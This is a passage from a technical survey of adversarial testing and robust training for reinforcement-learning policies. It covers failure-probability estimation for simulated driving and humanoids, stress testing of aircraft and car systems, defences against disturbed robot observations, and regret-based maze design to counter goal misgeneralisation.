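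Now suppose the car also crashes on one in 10,000 of the gentle tracks, which doubles its failure probability. About 95% of the time, the 500 gentle episodes will include no crash, and the estimate will be around half the true value. If a crash occurs, it counts as about two, because gentle tracks are half as common in the test as usual. The estimate then jumps to about 21 in 10,000, about ten times the true value.

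Uesato and colleagues draw starting conditions from the training distribution and keep each one with a probability equal to the square root of its rating. A pose that the predictor rates 100 times riskier than another is ten times as likely to be tested. If the ratings are accurate, this method gives the least variable estimate.

An estimate counted as reliable if it came within a factor of three of the true value 95% of the time. For driving, a reliable estimate took 750 episodes with the predictor and 11,000 with random testing. For the humanoid, it took 15,000 episodes with the predictor and 510,000 with random testing.

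Estimating the humanoid's risk therefore takes about 450 times as many episodes as finding one fall. A search can stop at the first failure, even if it would have kept finding the same weakness, but an estimate has to include every important kind of failure in roughly the right proportion, as the gentle tracks show. If the starting condition alone determined the outcome and the predictor were perfect, a single episode would give an accurate estimate. It takes 15,000 because the predictor makes errors and chance events occur during episodes.

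A developer who distrusts the predictor can run random testing alongside it and use the random estimate if random testing finds several failures. Running both takes at most twice as many episodes as random testing alone.

### Choosing among fifty humanoids

Risk estimates can also help developers choose which policy to deploy. Uesato and colleagues saved 50 versions of the humanoid policy at even intervals during training, excluding the beginning, and tried to pick the safest. After 500,000 random episodes, 36 of the 50 had never fallen, so random testing could not distinguish among those 36. Using the guided estimates, the researchers soon ruled out the weakest versions and chose one that was more than three times as reliable, measured by the expected number of episodes before a fall.

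To check these choices, the researchers ran each version for 160,000 random episodes, 8 million in total, which took 231 days of processor time. Reliability did not rise steadily over training, and the final version was not a good choice. Late versions may fall so rarely that ordinary training has almost nothing to correct, which would explain this result.

Researchers still use tests that are much too small to reveal such differences. *Learning Reusable Hybrid Motion Priors for Humanoid Locomotion from Motion Imitation* (2026) reports 21 falls in 1,024 simulated runs of a walking humanoid, enough runs to measure a fall rate of 2% but not a much lower one.

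The study used its failure predictor to improve a policy only by choosing among saved versions. The driving policies had already trained on tracks with sharper turns than the test tracks, which cut their crashes about twentyfold, but the researchers had designed that harder distribution by hand. The adversary also stayed within the training distribution. It could not put another car on the track or push the humanoid, so the results do not show how the policies would cope with either.

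### Searches that use near misses

The two simulators output only whether the policy failed, but most older methods for finding rare events need a graded score of how close each run came to failure, so they can improve step by step. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the failure probability. Uesato and colleagues worked on the first and third.

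*Adaptive stress testing* looks for the most likely failure. The adversary controls random events throughout an episode, such as a pilot's manoeuvres, rather than only its start. It receives a reward for a collision, a penalty for the distance by which it misses one, and a further penalty for each improbable event. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) applied the method to a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft. The researchers ran 2,000 search iterations on each of 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft. In 18 encounters, they found a near mid-air collision, meaning that the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The other 82 are inconclusive, since a collision may have been impossible or the search may have missed it.

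Encounters between three aircraft revealed a more useful failure. In rare cases, all three received conflicting coordination messages, and the system instructed them all to climb at the same rate. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it. Many of the other collisions happened only when pilots did something very unlikely, such as manoeuvring aggressively against the system's advice.

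*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports a similar difficulty with a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. In two of its three scenarios, the pedestrian was to blame for the collision, so those collisions did not show how to improve the car. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019), Corso, Du and colleagues observe that the method tends to find unavoidable failures and to keep finding the same types. They found a wider range by building knowledge about driving into the search.

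The crossing experiment also compared two kinds of adversary. One learned by trial and error and needed 0.8 to 1 million simulator steps per scenario. The other used tree search, which explores branching sequences of events, and needed 1.85 million to 1.6 billion. However, the tree-search figures include a factor of 100 to allow for repeated runs. Without it, tree search would have needed about 6 and 16 times as many steps as the learned adversary in two scenarios, and about a fortieth as many in the third.

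In *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden had an adversary drive the car in front of the one being tested. The adversary earned more reward as the gap between the cars shrank, and limits on its speed and acceleration kept its driving plausible. They tested two car-following policies, one trained by imitation and the other by reinforcement learning. Neither had crashed in ten simulated hours of ordinary testing. The imitation policy looked safer because its smallest gap to the lead car was 1.7 seconds, compared with 1.1 seconds for the other policy.

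The adversary reversed that ranking. Over 100,000 episodes of up to five minutes, divided equally between the policies, it caused 11,227 collisions with the imitation policy and 16 with the other policy. All 16 happened when the lead car could go faster than in the policy's training. Within the training speed range, the adversary needed an average of 563 episodes to cause its first collision with the imitation policy, because it had to learn how from scratch. Each adversary tended to settle on one tactic, and separate training runs produced different tactics. A developer would therefore need several adversaries to get a reasonable picture of the policy's weaknesses.

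A graded score can help with risk estimates too. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) applies importance sampling at every time step. A neural network sets each disturbance based on the system's current state. The paper tests this method on a pendulum, a car at a crossing and two aircraft systems, with failure probabilities of 2 to 7 in 100,000. At those rates, random testing would produce about one to three failures in 50,000 episodes. The method's average error was 6% to 18%, compared with 28% to 81% for random testing.

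The pendulum could fall to the left or the right. An older technique, the cross-entropy method, learned to push it in only one direction, so its estimates were about 54% too low. Repeated trials gave nearly the same wrong answer, which would have made the estimates look reliable.

Later work addresses the same problem in other ways. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) trains a generative model to produce crashes and scores the model on how many it produces and how varied and realistic they are. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) derives error bounds for importance sampling with a limited number of runs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies importance sampling to rare errors by language models.

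### From testing to training

The closest successor to the 2018 study, *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026), uses a failure predictor to train the policy as well as to test it. The method runs the current policy, trains a risk model on its failures and uses that model to choose situations for further training, then repeats the cycle with the improved policy. Because each round supplies new failures, the method depends less on late failures resembling early ones. The finished system uses the original policy in ordinary situations and switches to the retrained one when the estimated risk is high.

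The main test of rare failures was a simulated four-legged robot walking over bumps and hollows. Its failure rate, measured by importance sampling with about 120,000 episodes for each system, fell from 3.58 to 1.47 per 10,000 episodes. Six rounds of training brought the rate down to 2.43, with almost all of that improvement in the first three. Changing the risk level at which the system switches policies lowered it the rest of the way, with no further training.

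Training on randomly chosen terrain never got the rate below 3.57, but that comparison is weak because the two methods used different training settings and amounts of data. A simulated robot arm that had to work while being pushed gives a fairer comparison. After twelve rounds with the same optimiser settings, its failure rate fell from 5.84% to 2.34% with guided training and to 3.36% with random training. This is good evidence that guidance helps, although failures this common are also easy to find at random.

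Retraining can also introduce new failures. In nearly 120,000 matched episodes, weighted towards risky terrain, the four-legged robot's new system succeeded 681 times where the original had failed, and failed 335 times where the original had succeeded. Henry Liu, who directs a vehicle-testing centre at the University of Michigan, calls this the "seesaw problem". University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026) describes a study in which researchers trained a driving policy on near misses as well as crashes. Near misses were a thousand times as common in simulation, so they provided extra examples, much as the humanoid's weaker versions did. The researchers report a 90% improvement in safety performance, but that figure alone doesn't show how rare the remaining crashes were.

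The total amount of data that guided training needs is still unclear. He et al. leave the data for the risk model out of their main comparisons, and collecting it took 40,000 extra simulated scenes for one set of robot-arm tasks. The four-legged robot also initially failed about 40 times as often as the humanoid, so the risk model had many more failures to learn from.

The same risk model chose the training situations, controlled the switch between policies and selected the test episodes. Every terrain had some chance of entering the test, so the estimate is right on average. But if the model wrongly rates some kind of terrain as safe, that terrain will rarely appear in training or testing, and the system will tend not to switch policies there. A new adversary, trained against the finished system, would be a more independent check.

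## Simulated robots: training against disturbed observations and forces

Studies of simulated robots often test a finished policy against a *fresh adversary*, which is trained against that policy but was not used to train it. The test can show whether the benefits of adversarial training hold against a new adversary. Most of these studies use a few simple bodies in the physics simulator MuJoCo: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and the half-cheetah, a two-dimensional runner with two legs and six motorised joints. The policy earns reward mainly by moving forward.

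### Forces and false readings

Uesato and colleagues let their adversary choose only how an episode began. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, the adversary acts at every time step by pushing on the robot's body. It pushes the hopper's foot, for example, or the half-cheetah's torso and both feet:

$$s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t, f_t), \qquad r^{\text{adv}}_t = -r_t$$

Here $s_t$ is the robot's state at step $t$, $a_t$ is the policy's action, $f_t$ is the adversary's force and $P$ is the simulator's physics. The adversary's reward $r^{\text{adv}}_t$ is the negative of the policy's reward $r_t$.

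The reasoning is that many simulator errors have the same effect as an extra force. If a real floor is rougher than the simulated one, the difference acts like extra drag on the foot. A policy that has learned to withstand well-aimed pushes may therefore cope with floors and body weights that were not in its training. The force needs a limit because very large forces make training unstable.

Training alternates between improving the policy against a frozen adversary and improving the adversary against a frozen policy. The researchers trained 50 policies per task this way, then froze them and trained new adversaries against them. The trained policies performed better under attack than ordinary ones. On four of the five tasks, they also earned more reward than ordinary policies when nothing disturbed them.

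Another line of work leaves the physics alone and falsifies what the policy perceives:

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde s_t), \qquad \|\tilde s_t - s_t\|_\infty \le \eta$$

The policy $\pi$ receives the false reading $\tilde s_t$ instead of the true state, and each number in it may differ from the true value by at most the bound $\eta$. Typical bounds are 0.15 for the half-cheetah, 0.075 for the hopper and 0.05 for the walker, on a scale where each number has a standard deviation of about 1. One error of that size does little harm, but the adversary can introduce one at every step, always in the most damaging direction, and the resulting small mistakes can build up until the robot falls.

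### Training with a learned adversary

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) treats the search for the worst false readings as a second reinforcement-learning problem. The adversary observes the true state, outputs a false one and receives the negative of the policy's reward. Like the force version, the method, alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), alternates between training the policy and training the adversary. In the SA-ATLA variant, the adversary has to choose one number for each of the robot's readings, 17 for the half-cheetah, so it learns slowly when a robot has many sensors.

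*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) introduces PA-ATLA, which reduces the adversary's task to choosing a target action for the robot, only six numbers for the half-cheetah. A single gradient step then finds a false reading that pushes the policy towards that action. The paper warns that a policy may adapt to the type of adversary it trains with. In its tests, SA-ATLA and PA-ATLA each beat the other against the type of adversary it trained with, though PA-ATLA had the larger advantage.

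### Training without an adversary

Other methods calculate how far a false reading could move the policy's actions, and train the policy to limit the damage. SA-Reg, from *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020), adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{ordinary}}(\theta) + \lambda \sum_{s}\ \max_{\|\tilde s - s\|_\infty \le \eta} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s),\ \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \tilde s)\big)$$

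The sum runs over a batch of recorded states, $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the false reading changes the policy's distribution over actions. These policies draw each joint's action from a bell curve. The penalty for a joint is half the squared shift in the curve's centre, divided by the curve's variance.

The SA-Reg penalty is based on a theorem that even the best adversary can reduce the reward by at most a constant times the largest change in the action distribution over all states. But training lowers the penalty only in the states it samples. SA-Reg also treats a harmless change of action the same as one that tips the robot over.

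Radial takes account of whether an action was good or bad. It builds on PPO, a standard algorithm that records the policy's actions and estimates each one's *advantage* $A_t$, meaning how much better it turned out than expected. PPO then makes good actions more probable and bad ones less so. Radial does the same for a pessimistic version of the policy:

$$w_t = \frac{\pi^{\text{wc}}_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}, \qquad L_{\text{Radial}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[\min\big(w_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(w_t)\,A_t\big)\big]$$

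The policy that collected the data is $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and the clipping keeps any one update small. The worst-case policy $\pi^{\text{wc}}$ gives good actions the lowest probability that a permitted false reading could produce, and bad actions the highest. To find these probabilities, Radial uses *convex relaxation*, which computes guaranteed limits on a network's outputs for all permitted readings at once. These limits can be wider than the true range of outputs. Radial treats each step separately, so it doesn't measure how damage accumulates over an episode.

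WocaR-RL does measure this, by training a second network $Q$ to predict long-run reward under attack. The network's training target is

$$y_t = r_t + \gamma \min_{\hat a \in \mathcal{A}(s_{t+1})} Q(s_{t+1}, \hat a)$$

where $\mathcal{A}(s_{t+1})$ is the set of actions that a false reading could induce in the next state, and $\gamma$, slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight. A 50-step gradient search finds the minimum. Training then favours actions with a high worst-case value and applies the SA-Reg penalty most heavily in states where a wrong action would cost the most.

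Advis, the newest of these methods, comes from Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*. It estimates long-run reward under attack from episodes that ordinary training has already recorded, so it needs no second network and no extra simulation. In its basic form the estimate is

$$\hat J(\pi^{\text{wc}}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\prod_{t}\frac{\pi^{\text{wc}}_\theta(a^i_t \mid s^i_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a^i_t \mid s^i_t)}\right)R_i$$

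where $R_i$ is the total reward of episode $i$ and $N$ is the number of episodes. An episode counts for more if Radial's worst-case policy would have been more likely to act that way. This is importance sampling again, applied to actions instead of starting poses. Training can then raise the estimate directly or shrink the gap between it and the ordinary return. Neither choice was best for every robot.

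The weights are fragile because they multiply over the steps of an episode. If the worst-case policy is just 1% less likely to take each recorded action, an episode of 1,000 steps gets a weight of about 0.00004. Advis therefore works on short stretches of an episode and raises $\eta$ gradually during training. The estimate is more a pessimistic training signal than a measurement. It isn't strictly the return of any real policy, because the worst-case probabilities are calculated from a false reading that depends on which action the robot took.

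### What the training takes

A gradient search for a bad reading takes $k$ small steps, each with a forward and a backward pass through the policy network. Updating the policy takes one more pair of passes, so each update needs about $k+1$ pairs instead of one. The search adds no simulator work. In Andam and colleagues' timings, ordinary PPO spent about 0.25 hours on the simulator and 0.92 hours on optimisation. If all of the optimisation time grew in proportion to the number of passes, a ten-step search would raise the total from about 1.2 hours to about 10.

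The obvious way to shorten training is to take fewer inner steps. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) reports that training with a penalty that used five inner steps took 70 to 125 seconds per 10,000 training steps on the half-cheetah, or roughly 4 to 7 hours over 2 million steps. The other methods in that comparison used two inner steps.

Andam and colleagues found that one step of power iteration estimated the worst case better than ten steps of the noisy gradient search originally used in SA-Reg. The gradient search needs random noise to get started because the penalty and its gradient are both zero at the true reading. They also found that a bug in the original SA-Reg code removed most of this noise early in training. Later projects that built on the code inherited the bug.

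Convex relaxation and a learned adversary both avoid the inner steps, but the adversary is a second policy to train, which roughly doubles the work. Andam and colleagues measured the training times below on the half-cheetah, with 2 million steps for every method.

| Method | Total time (hours) | Time in the simulator (hours) | Total relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no defence | 1.18 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
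| Advis, similar batch size to the others | 1.67 | 0.41 | 1.4 |
| SA-Reg | 2.19 | 0.38 | 1.9 |
| Radial | 2.40 | 0.38 | 2.0 |
| WocaR-RL | 2.49 | 0.38 | 2.1 |
| SA-ATLA | 2.53 | 0.77 | 2.1 |
| PA-ATLA | 4.57 | 2.83 | 3.9 |

The unit is almost certainly hours. A time of 1.18 hours means PPO runs about 470 steps a second, which is plausible on ordinary processors, whereas 1.18 minutes would mean 28,000.

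The 1.67 hours in the table for Advis is a fairer figure than the 0.87 hours it took in its normal configuration. The shorter time is less than PPO's, but in that configuration Advis ran five copies of the simulator in parallel, while the other methods ran two.

PA-ATLA's result seems at odds with the claim in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* that the method trains robust policies faster than ATLA when computing power is limited. The paper based that claim on good performance after half as many training steps or fewer. PA-ATLA may well need fewer steps, but each step takes longer because it computes a gradient every time the adversary acts. In this comparison, it would have to use about 45% fewer steps than SA-ATLA to finish at the same time.

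### Testing against 2,328 adversaries

Every method in the table trains for a few hours at most, and Andam and colleagues spent far more computation on checking the results. They tested each defence against 2,328 learned adversaries of three types:

- 600 learned false readings directly, as in SA-ATLA.
- 1,296 chose a target action first, as in PA-ATLA.
- 432 used Robust SARSA, which learns how valuable each action is to the policy and then looks for readings that lead to bad ones.

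Within each type, the adversaries differed in their learning rates and other training settings. Earlier studies typically used 30 to 200 adversaries.

Each of the 2,328 adversaries faced the policy for 1,000 episodes, or about 2.3 million episodes per defence. Most of the adversaries trained for 2 million steps, as long as the policy itself. Training them all took about 4.2 billion steps, roughly 2,000 times the policy's own training. For each robot, testing all six defences took about 8,292 CPU-hours, or nearly 1,400 per defence, not counting the earlier search for good training settings.

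The next table gives each defence's ordinary reward, followed by its reward under the most damaging adversary.

| Defence | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 4,903 → 3,796 | 3,555 → 1,129 | 6,129 → 401 |
| Radial | 4,054 → 4,028 | 3,487 → 859 | 3,114 → 543 |
| SA-ATLA | 5,401 → 343 | 3,261 → 869 | 6,132 → 222 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 → 1,934 | 3,106 → 615 | 5,781 → 1,624 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 → −89 | 3,317 → 596 | 6,403 → 185 |
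| Advis | 4,781 → 4,111 | 2,600 → 1,569 | 4,627 → 2,155 |

SA-ATLA's half-cheetah is the most worrying case. It had trained against an adversary that directly falsified its readings, yet a new adversary of the same type did it the most damage, cutting its reward by 94%. Training had prepared the policy for the adversaries it encountered, but they were evidently a poor sample of the possible ones.

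A narrower test can make a policy look more robust than it is, as PA-ATLA's walker shows. Against the 600 adversaries that falsified readings directly, its reward never fell below 4,701, or 81% of its ordinary level, but the Robust SARSA attack reduced it to 1,624.

An adversary's settings matter as much as its type. The researchers tested 432 settings for the target-action adversary against each of the six defences, and the most damaging 5% overlapped little from one defence to another. Settings that work well against one defence are therefore a poor guide to what will work against another. If only 1% of settings produce an adversary that can break a policy, a test of 30 random settings will miss all of them about 74% of the time.

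For the same reason, an average over adversaries can hide very poor returns against some of them. In one comparison of five policies, the policy with the best mean and median had catastrophic returns against the strongest adversaries, while another policy had no catastrophic returns. Andam and colleagues recommend using the minimum or the average over the worst few per cent, but the ranking can still depend on the percentage chosen. On the walker, Advis did better than SA-Reg over the worst 1% or 2% of adversaries but worse over larger fractions, up to 10%, the largest examined.

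A test may not need thousands of adversaries. The researchers also tried Robust SARSA with 7 to 56 randomly chosen settings instead of the full grid of 144. The strongest attack from the random settings was never stronger than the grid's, but it came closer to matching it as the number of settings grew.

Advis has the best worst-case score on all three robots, but two things weaken the comparison. Results varied widely on the walker, where the standard deviation was 1,463 for Advis and 2,097 for SA-Reg under their most damaging attacks. The researchers also chose each method's final training settings by its performance against the same full set of adversaries that produced the published scores, so all of the scores are probably somewhat inflated. A stricter test would introduce new adversaries after the settings were chosen.

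### The price in ordinary reward

In the table, the policies with the highest ordinary reward were often the most vulnerable to attack. WocaR-RL had the highest ordinary reward on both the half-cheetah and the walker, and the lowest reward under attack on both. Advis's ordinary reward was 27% below the best on the hopper and 28% below the best on the walker. Radial's half-cheetah lost under 1% of its reward to the strongest attack, but it also had the lowest ordinary reward of the six. The table contains only defended policies, so it doesn't show exactly how much ordinary reward they give up relative to plain PPO.

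Whether Advis's lower ordinary reward is acceptable depends on how likely an attack is. Suppose a walker meets the worst adversary in a fraction $p$ of its episodes and nothing unusual in the rest. Advis then has a higher average reward than WocaR-RL once $p$ exceeds about 47%. If a fall only reduces reward, Advis is the worse choice unless attacks are very common, but its lower ordinary reward may be easy to justify if a fall is catastrophic.

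### Larger and different disturbances

Disturbances from real sensors and floors can exceed the bound a researcher chose, so it matters how the policies behave outside it. Andam and colleagues tested this with Robust SARSA attacks. Advis's walker earned a reward of 3,190 at the usual bound of 0.05, but only 1,936 at 0.075 and 910 at 0.1, a 71% drop when the bound doubled. It still did better than SA-Reg and Radial at every size tested, so the training helped outside the bound, but much less.

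*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* also tested policies on changes to the robot and the floor, training them with standard values for mass and friction and then varying both. For most combinations, policies trained against pushes earned much more reward than ordinary ones. This supports the original idea that pushes during training can stand in for errors in the simulator.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader version of this test in *RobustRLlib*, with 14 robust methods, six standard ones and 220 kinds of disturbance. For the running and hopping robots, they changed gravity, body shape and motor strength by 10% at the mildest level and 40% at the most severe. On a scale that makes scores comparable across tasks, the robust methods were 10.3 points ahead of the standard ones at the mildest level and 5.1 points ahead at the most severe. Both groups got worse as the changes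 grew. The robust group includes several methods with no adversary, so these figures describe robust training in general.

A method's intended purpose also did not reliably predict where it would do well. A version of ATLA that adds memory and an SA-Reg-style penalty did best on false observations, as intended, but also on disturbed actions. *Domain randomisation*, which varies the simulator's physical properties at random during training, did best under changed physics, ahead of the force adversary designed for that purpose. The methods used different underlying learning algorithms, which accounts for some of the difference. Even so, a developer worried about changed physics should probably try domain randomisation before training an adversary.

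Combined disturbances were worse than any single one. Chen and colleagues took the enhanced version of ATLA, their strongest method that learns by interacting with a simulator, and tested its hopper with altered friction, mass and motor strength, occasional pushes, noisy motors and delayed actions all at once. Its score fell below half of normal. Delays of one or two control steps (8 to 16 milliseconds) alone lowered the score by about two-thirds. A late correction can make a balancing robot fall, and training with false readings apparently does little to prepare a policy for delays.

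### What should count as robust

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, argues that bounded disturbances are the wrong target. The experiments use Atari policies that take the screen image as input, and alter that image by blurring it, rotating it a few degrees, shifting it by a pixel or two, or changing its brightness. These changes require no knowledge of the policy. In *James Bond*, shifting the image by one pixel lowered a policy's score by 87%, while an optimised adversarial attack lowered it by 45%.

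Korkmaz then compared ordinary policies with policies trained to resist bounded pixel changes, including some that their developers called certified robust. The adversarially trained policies were more vulnerable than the ordinary ones to several of the simple changes. Korkmaz also says in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that certified adversarial training limits how well policies generalise.

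These results don't contradict the certificates, which cover only small changes to each pixel. Moving an image by one pixel is barely noticeable to a person, but it can turn a dark pixel at the edge of an object bright, which is a far larger change than the bound allows. Letting the adversary shift and rotate images as well would probably fix the particular weaknesses Korkmaz found, but someone would have to think of each kind of change in advance. It is unclear how much of this applies to robots that sense joint angles instead of images.

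The most direct evidence about real robots is also discouraging. In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2021), a wheeled robot learned from human demonstrations to follow a person from about a metre away. A single network mapped 541 laser distance readings to one of seven movement commands. The researchers wanted a guarantee that the robot would never drive forward when something was less than 20 centimetres ahead, so they trained the network on the worst case among all sets of readings with an obstacle that close.

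The rule had three levels of strictness. At the mildest level, it applied only if at least three neighbouring laser beams detected a close object. At the next level, one beam was enough. The strictest level also covered a wider range of values for the other beams. The network with ordinary training completed all seven test courses. The networks with the guarantee completed five, four and none, from the mildest level to the strictest.

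Lechner and colleagues give a theoretical reason for this. Their training continues until the worst error inside the protected region is below a threshold. If the network can't get its overall error that low, its remaining errors must on average be larger outside the region. As this predicts, the two milder networks failed only while driving forward, close to the boundary of the protected region.

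The researchers trained a second network, which recognised the person's hand gestures from camera images, against small pixel changes instead. When trained against changes of one step on the 8-bit colour scale, it misread two gestures across seven scenarios, the same number as after ordinary training. When trained against changes of two steps, which are still invisible to a person, it misread 18.

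None of the seven courses included an adversary, so they measured how much performance was lost to the guarantee but not how much protection it gave. The researchers could attack the ordinary network so that it drove forward with a large object 10 centimetres in front of it, while the other three networks were immune to such attacks. The laser network had only 2,705 training examples. A larger network with more data might lose less performance, because Mądry and colleagues found that robust image classifiers need extra capacity.

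Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, tried newer training methods on simulated driving, robot navigation and gesture recognition. They found some progress but concluded that robust training needed to improve further before it would benefit robots in practice.

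## Simulated mazes: letting an adversary choose the training environment

A simulated mouse is trained to find cheese in mazes. In nearly every training maze the cheese is in the top-left corner, so going to the corner earns almost as much reward as going to the cheese. If the mouse learns to go to the corner, it will keep doing so when the cheese is somewhere else. It sees the maze accurately and moves through it competently, so training it against false readings or pushes would not help. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an adversary that chooses the mazes could prevent this failure.

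*Goal misgeneralisation* is the competent pursuit of a proxy goal in new situations, a malign failure in Christiano's terms. One example is the coin-collecting agent described earlier, which Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained on the video game CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). They also trained a simulated mouse with cheese always in the upper right corner of a maze, and it kept going to that corner after they moved the cheese. Another agent, which had learned to reach a yellow line, had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, although its training had not determined whether colour or shape mattered.

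More varied training helps. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training games greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each game was also enough. The mouse needed more variety. It relied on location until the cheese could appear in quite a large region around the corner. All these remedies require the developer to know which feature to vary, but an adversary might find it automatically.

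### Why the adversary maximises regret

Researchers call each particular maze a *level*. The regret of policy $\pi$ on level $\theta$ is

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

where $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the policy's expected return on that level and the maximum is the best return that any policy could achieve there. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mazes, the cheese is worth 1 if the mouse reaches it in one step and 0.1% less for each further step. If the cheese is 20 steps away, the best possible return is about 0.98.

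Suppose the mouse runs to an empty corner in that maze and never finds the cheese. Its return is 0 and its regret is 0.98. If walls surround the cheese completely, the return is again 0, but the regret is also 0 because no policy could do better. An adversary that minimises the mouse's reward gets the same score from both mazes, and walling off the cheese is the easier way to get it, whereas an adversary that maximises regret gains nothing from the unsolvable maze.

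Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried both kinds of adversary. In most runs with the reward-minimising kind, about 80% of the stored mazes were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of randomly generated mazes with cheese in the corner. The resulting policies did badly even when the cheese was in its usual place.

The same problem affects adversaries that apply forces to robots. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated hopper against adversaries that twisted its joints. They gradually strengthened the adversaries, then removed their limits after 300 rounds of training. The reward-minimising adversary drove the hopper's reward to zero for the rest of training, while the regret-maximising one kept the task solvable without a limit set by hand.

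Regret also gives a definite measure of how badly a policy has failed. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues' formal definition of goal misgeneralisation requires low reward without specifying what counts as low.

### From searching mazes to training on them

Researchers first searched for difficult mazes to test finished policies. In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis* (2019), Ruderman, Everett and colleagues studied agents that, on average, navigated three-dimensional mazes as well as people did. The researchers optimised the layout of the walls and found surprisingly simple mazes in which the agents never reached the goal. Many of these failures transferred to other agents, even ones with very different network designs, so a maze found using one agent can be a useful test for another.

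Dennis and colleagues made the search part of training. The best possible return is usually unknown, so their method, PAIRED, estimates it with a second policy called the *antagonist*:

1. The adversary builds a maze by placing the agent, the goal and the obstacles one at a time.
2. The policy and the antagonist each run several times in the maze, separately.
3. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best return minus the policy's average return.
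4. Training updates the adversary and the antagonist to increase this number, and the policy to reduce it.

Quick solutions earn more reward, so the adversary scores highest with the easiest maze that the policy fails and the antagonist solves. As the policy learns to solve easy mazes, the adversary has to build harder ones. If training reaches an equilibrium in which neither side can improve, the policy has the lowest possible worst-case regret, but training may never reach one.

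In PAIRED's first tests, its policies solved a labyrinth in 40% of trials and a harder maze in 18%, while policies trained on random mazes solved neither. In a later comparison in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), both kinds of policy solved the labyrinth in 45% of trials, and the randomly trained policies did better overall. The random mazes in that comparison contained from 0 to 60 blocks, which may have made random training a stronger baseline. PAIRED's adversary is also hard to train, because it places dozens of objects before it receives a score.

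*Prioritised level replay* avoids this difficulty by storing mazes instead of learning to build them. In its original form, from Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, the policy either tries a new random level or replays a stored one. After each run, the level gets a score based on how far the returns differed from the policy's own predictions. The probability of replaying level $i$ is

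$$P_i = (1-\rho)\,\frac{(1/\text{rank}_i)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j (1/\text{rank}_j)^{1/\tau}} + \rho\,\frac{c-c_i}{\sum_j (c-c_j)}$$

The level with the highest score has rank 1, and a smaller $\tau$ concentrates training on the top ranks. The second term favours levels that the policy has not played recently, where $c$ is the number of episodes so far, $c_i$ is the episode in which level $i$ was last played, and $\rho$ is the weight on this term. Without this term, the method would rely on old scores, which were computed with an earlier version of the policy.

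*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) replaced the score with an estimate of regret and trained the policy only on replayed levels, using new levels only for scoring. It did this because learning from random levels pulls the policy towards doing well on typical levels at the expense of the worst case. Jiang and colleagues prove that if a fraction $p$ of training uses replayed levels, and returns lie between 0 and 1, then at equilibrium the policy's worst-case regret is within $2(1-p)$ of the lowest possible. At $p = 0.5$ this guarantees nothing, because regret can't exceed 1 anyway, while at $p = 1$ the worst-case regret is the lowest possible.

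Replay can select only from the levels that random generation happens to produce. ACCEL, from *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, adds small random changes:

1. Generate some new levels, run the policy on them without training it, and store those with high estimated regret.
2. Train the policy on a selection of stored levels.
3. Edit those levels, for example by adding or removing a few walls.
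4. Run the policy on the edited levels, again without training, and store those with high estimated regret.

The method assumes that similar levels have similar regret, so one difficult maze can lead to many others. The table gives the average share of trials each method's policies solved across twelve test mazes.

| Training method | Trials solved |
|---|---|
| Reward-minimising adversary | 5% |
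| PAIRED | 39% |
| Random mazes | 62% |
| Level replay | 71% |
| ACCEL, starting from random mazes | 88% |
| ACCEL, starting from empty rooms | 90% |

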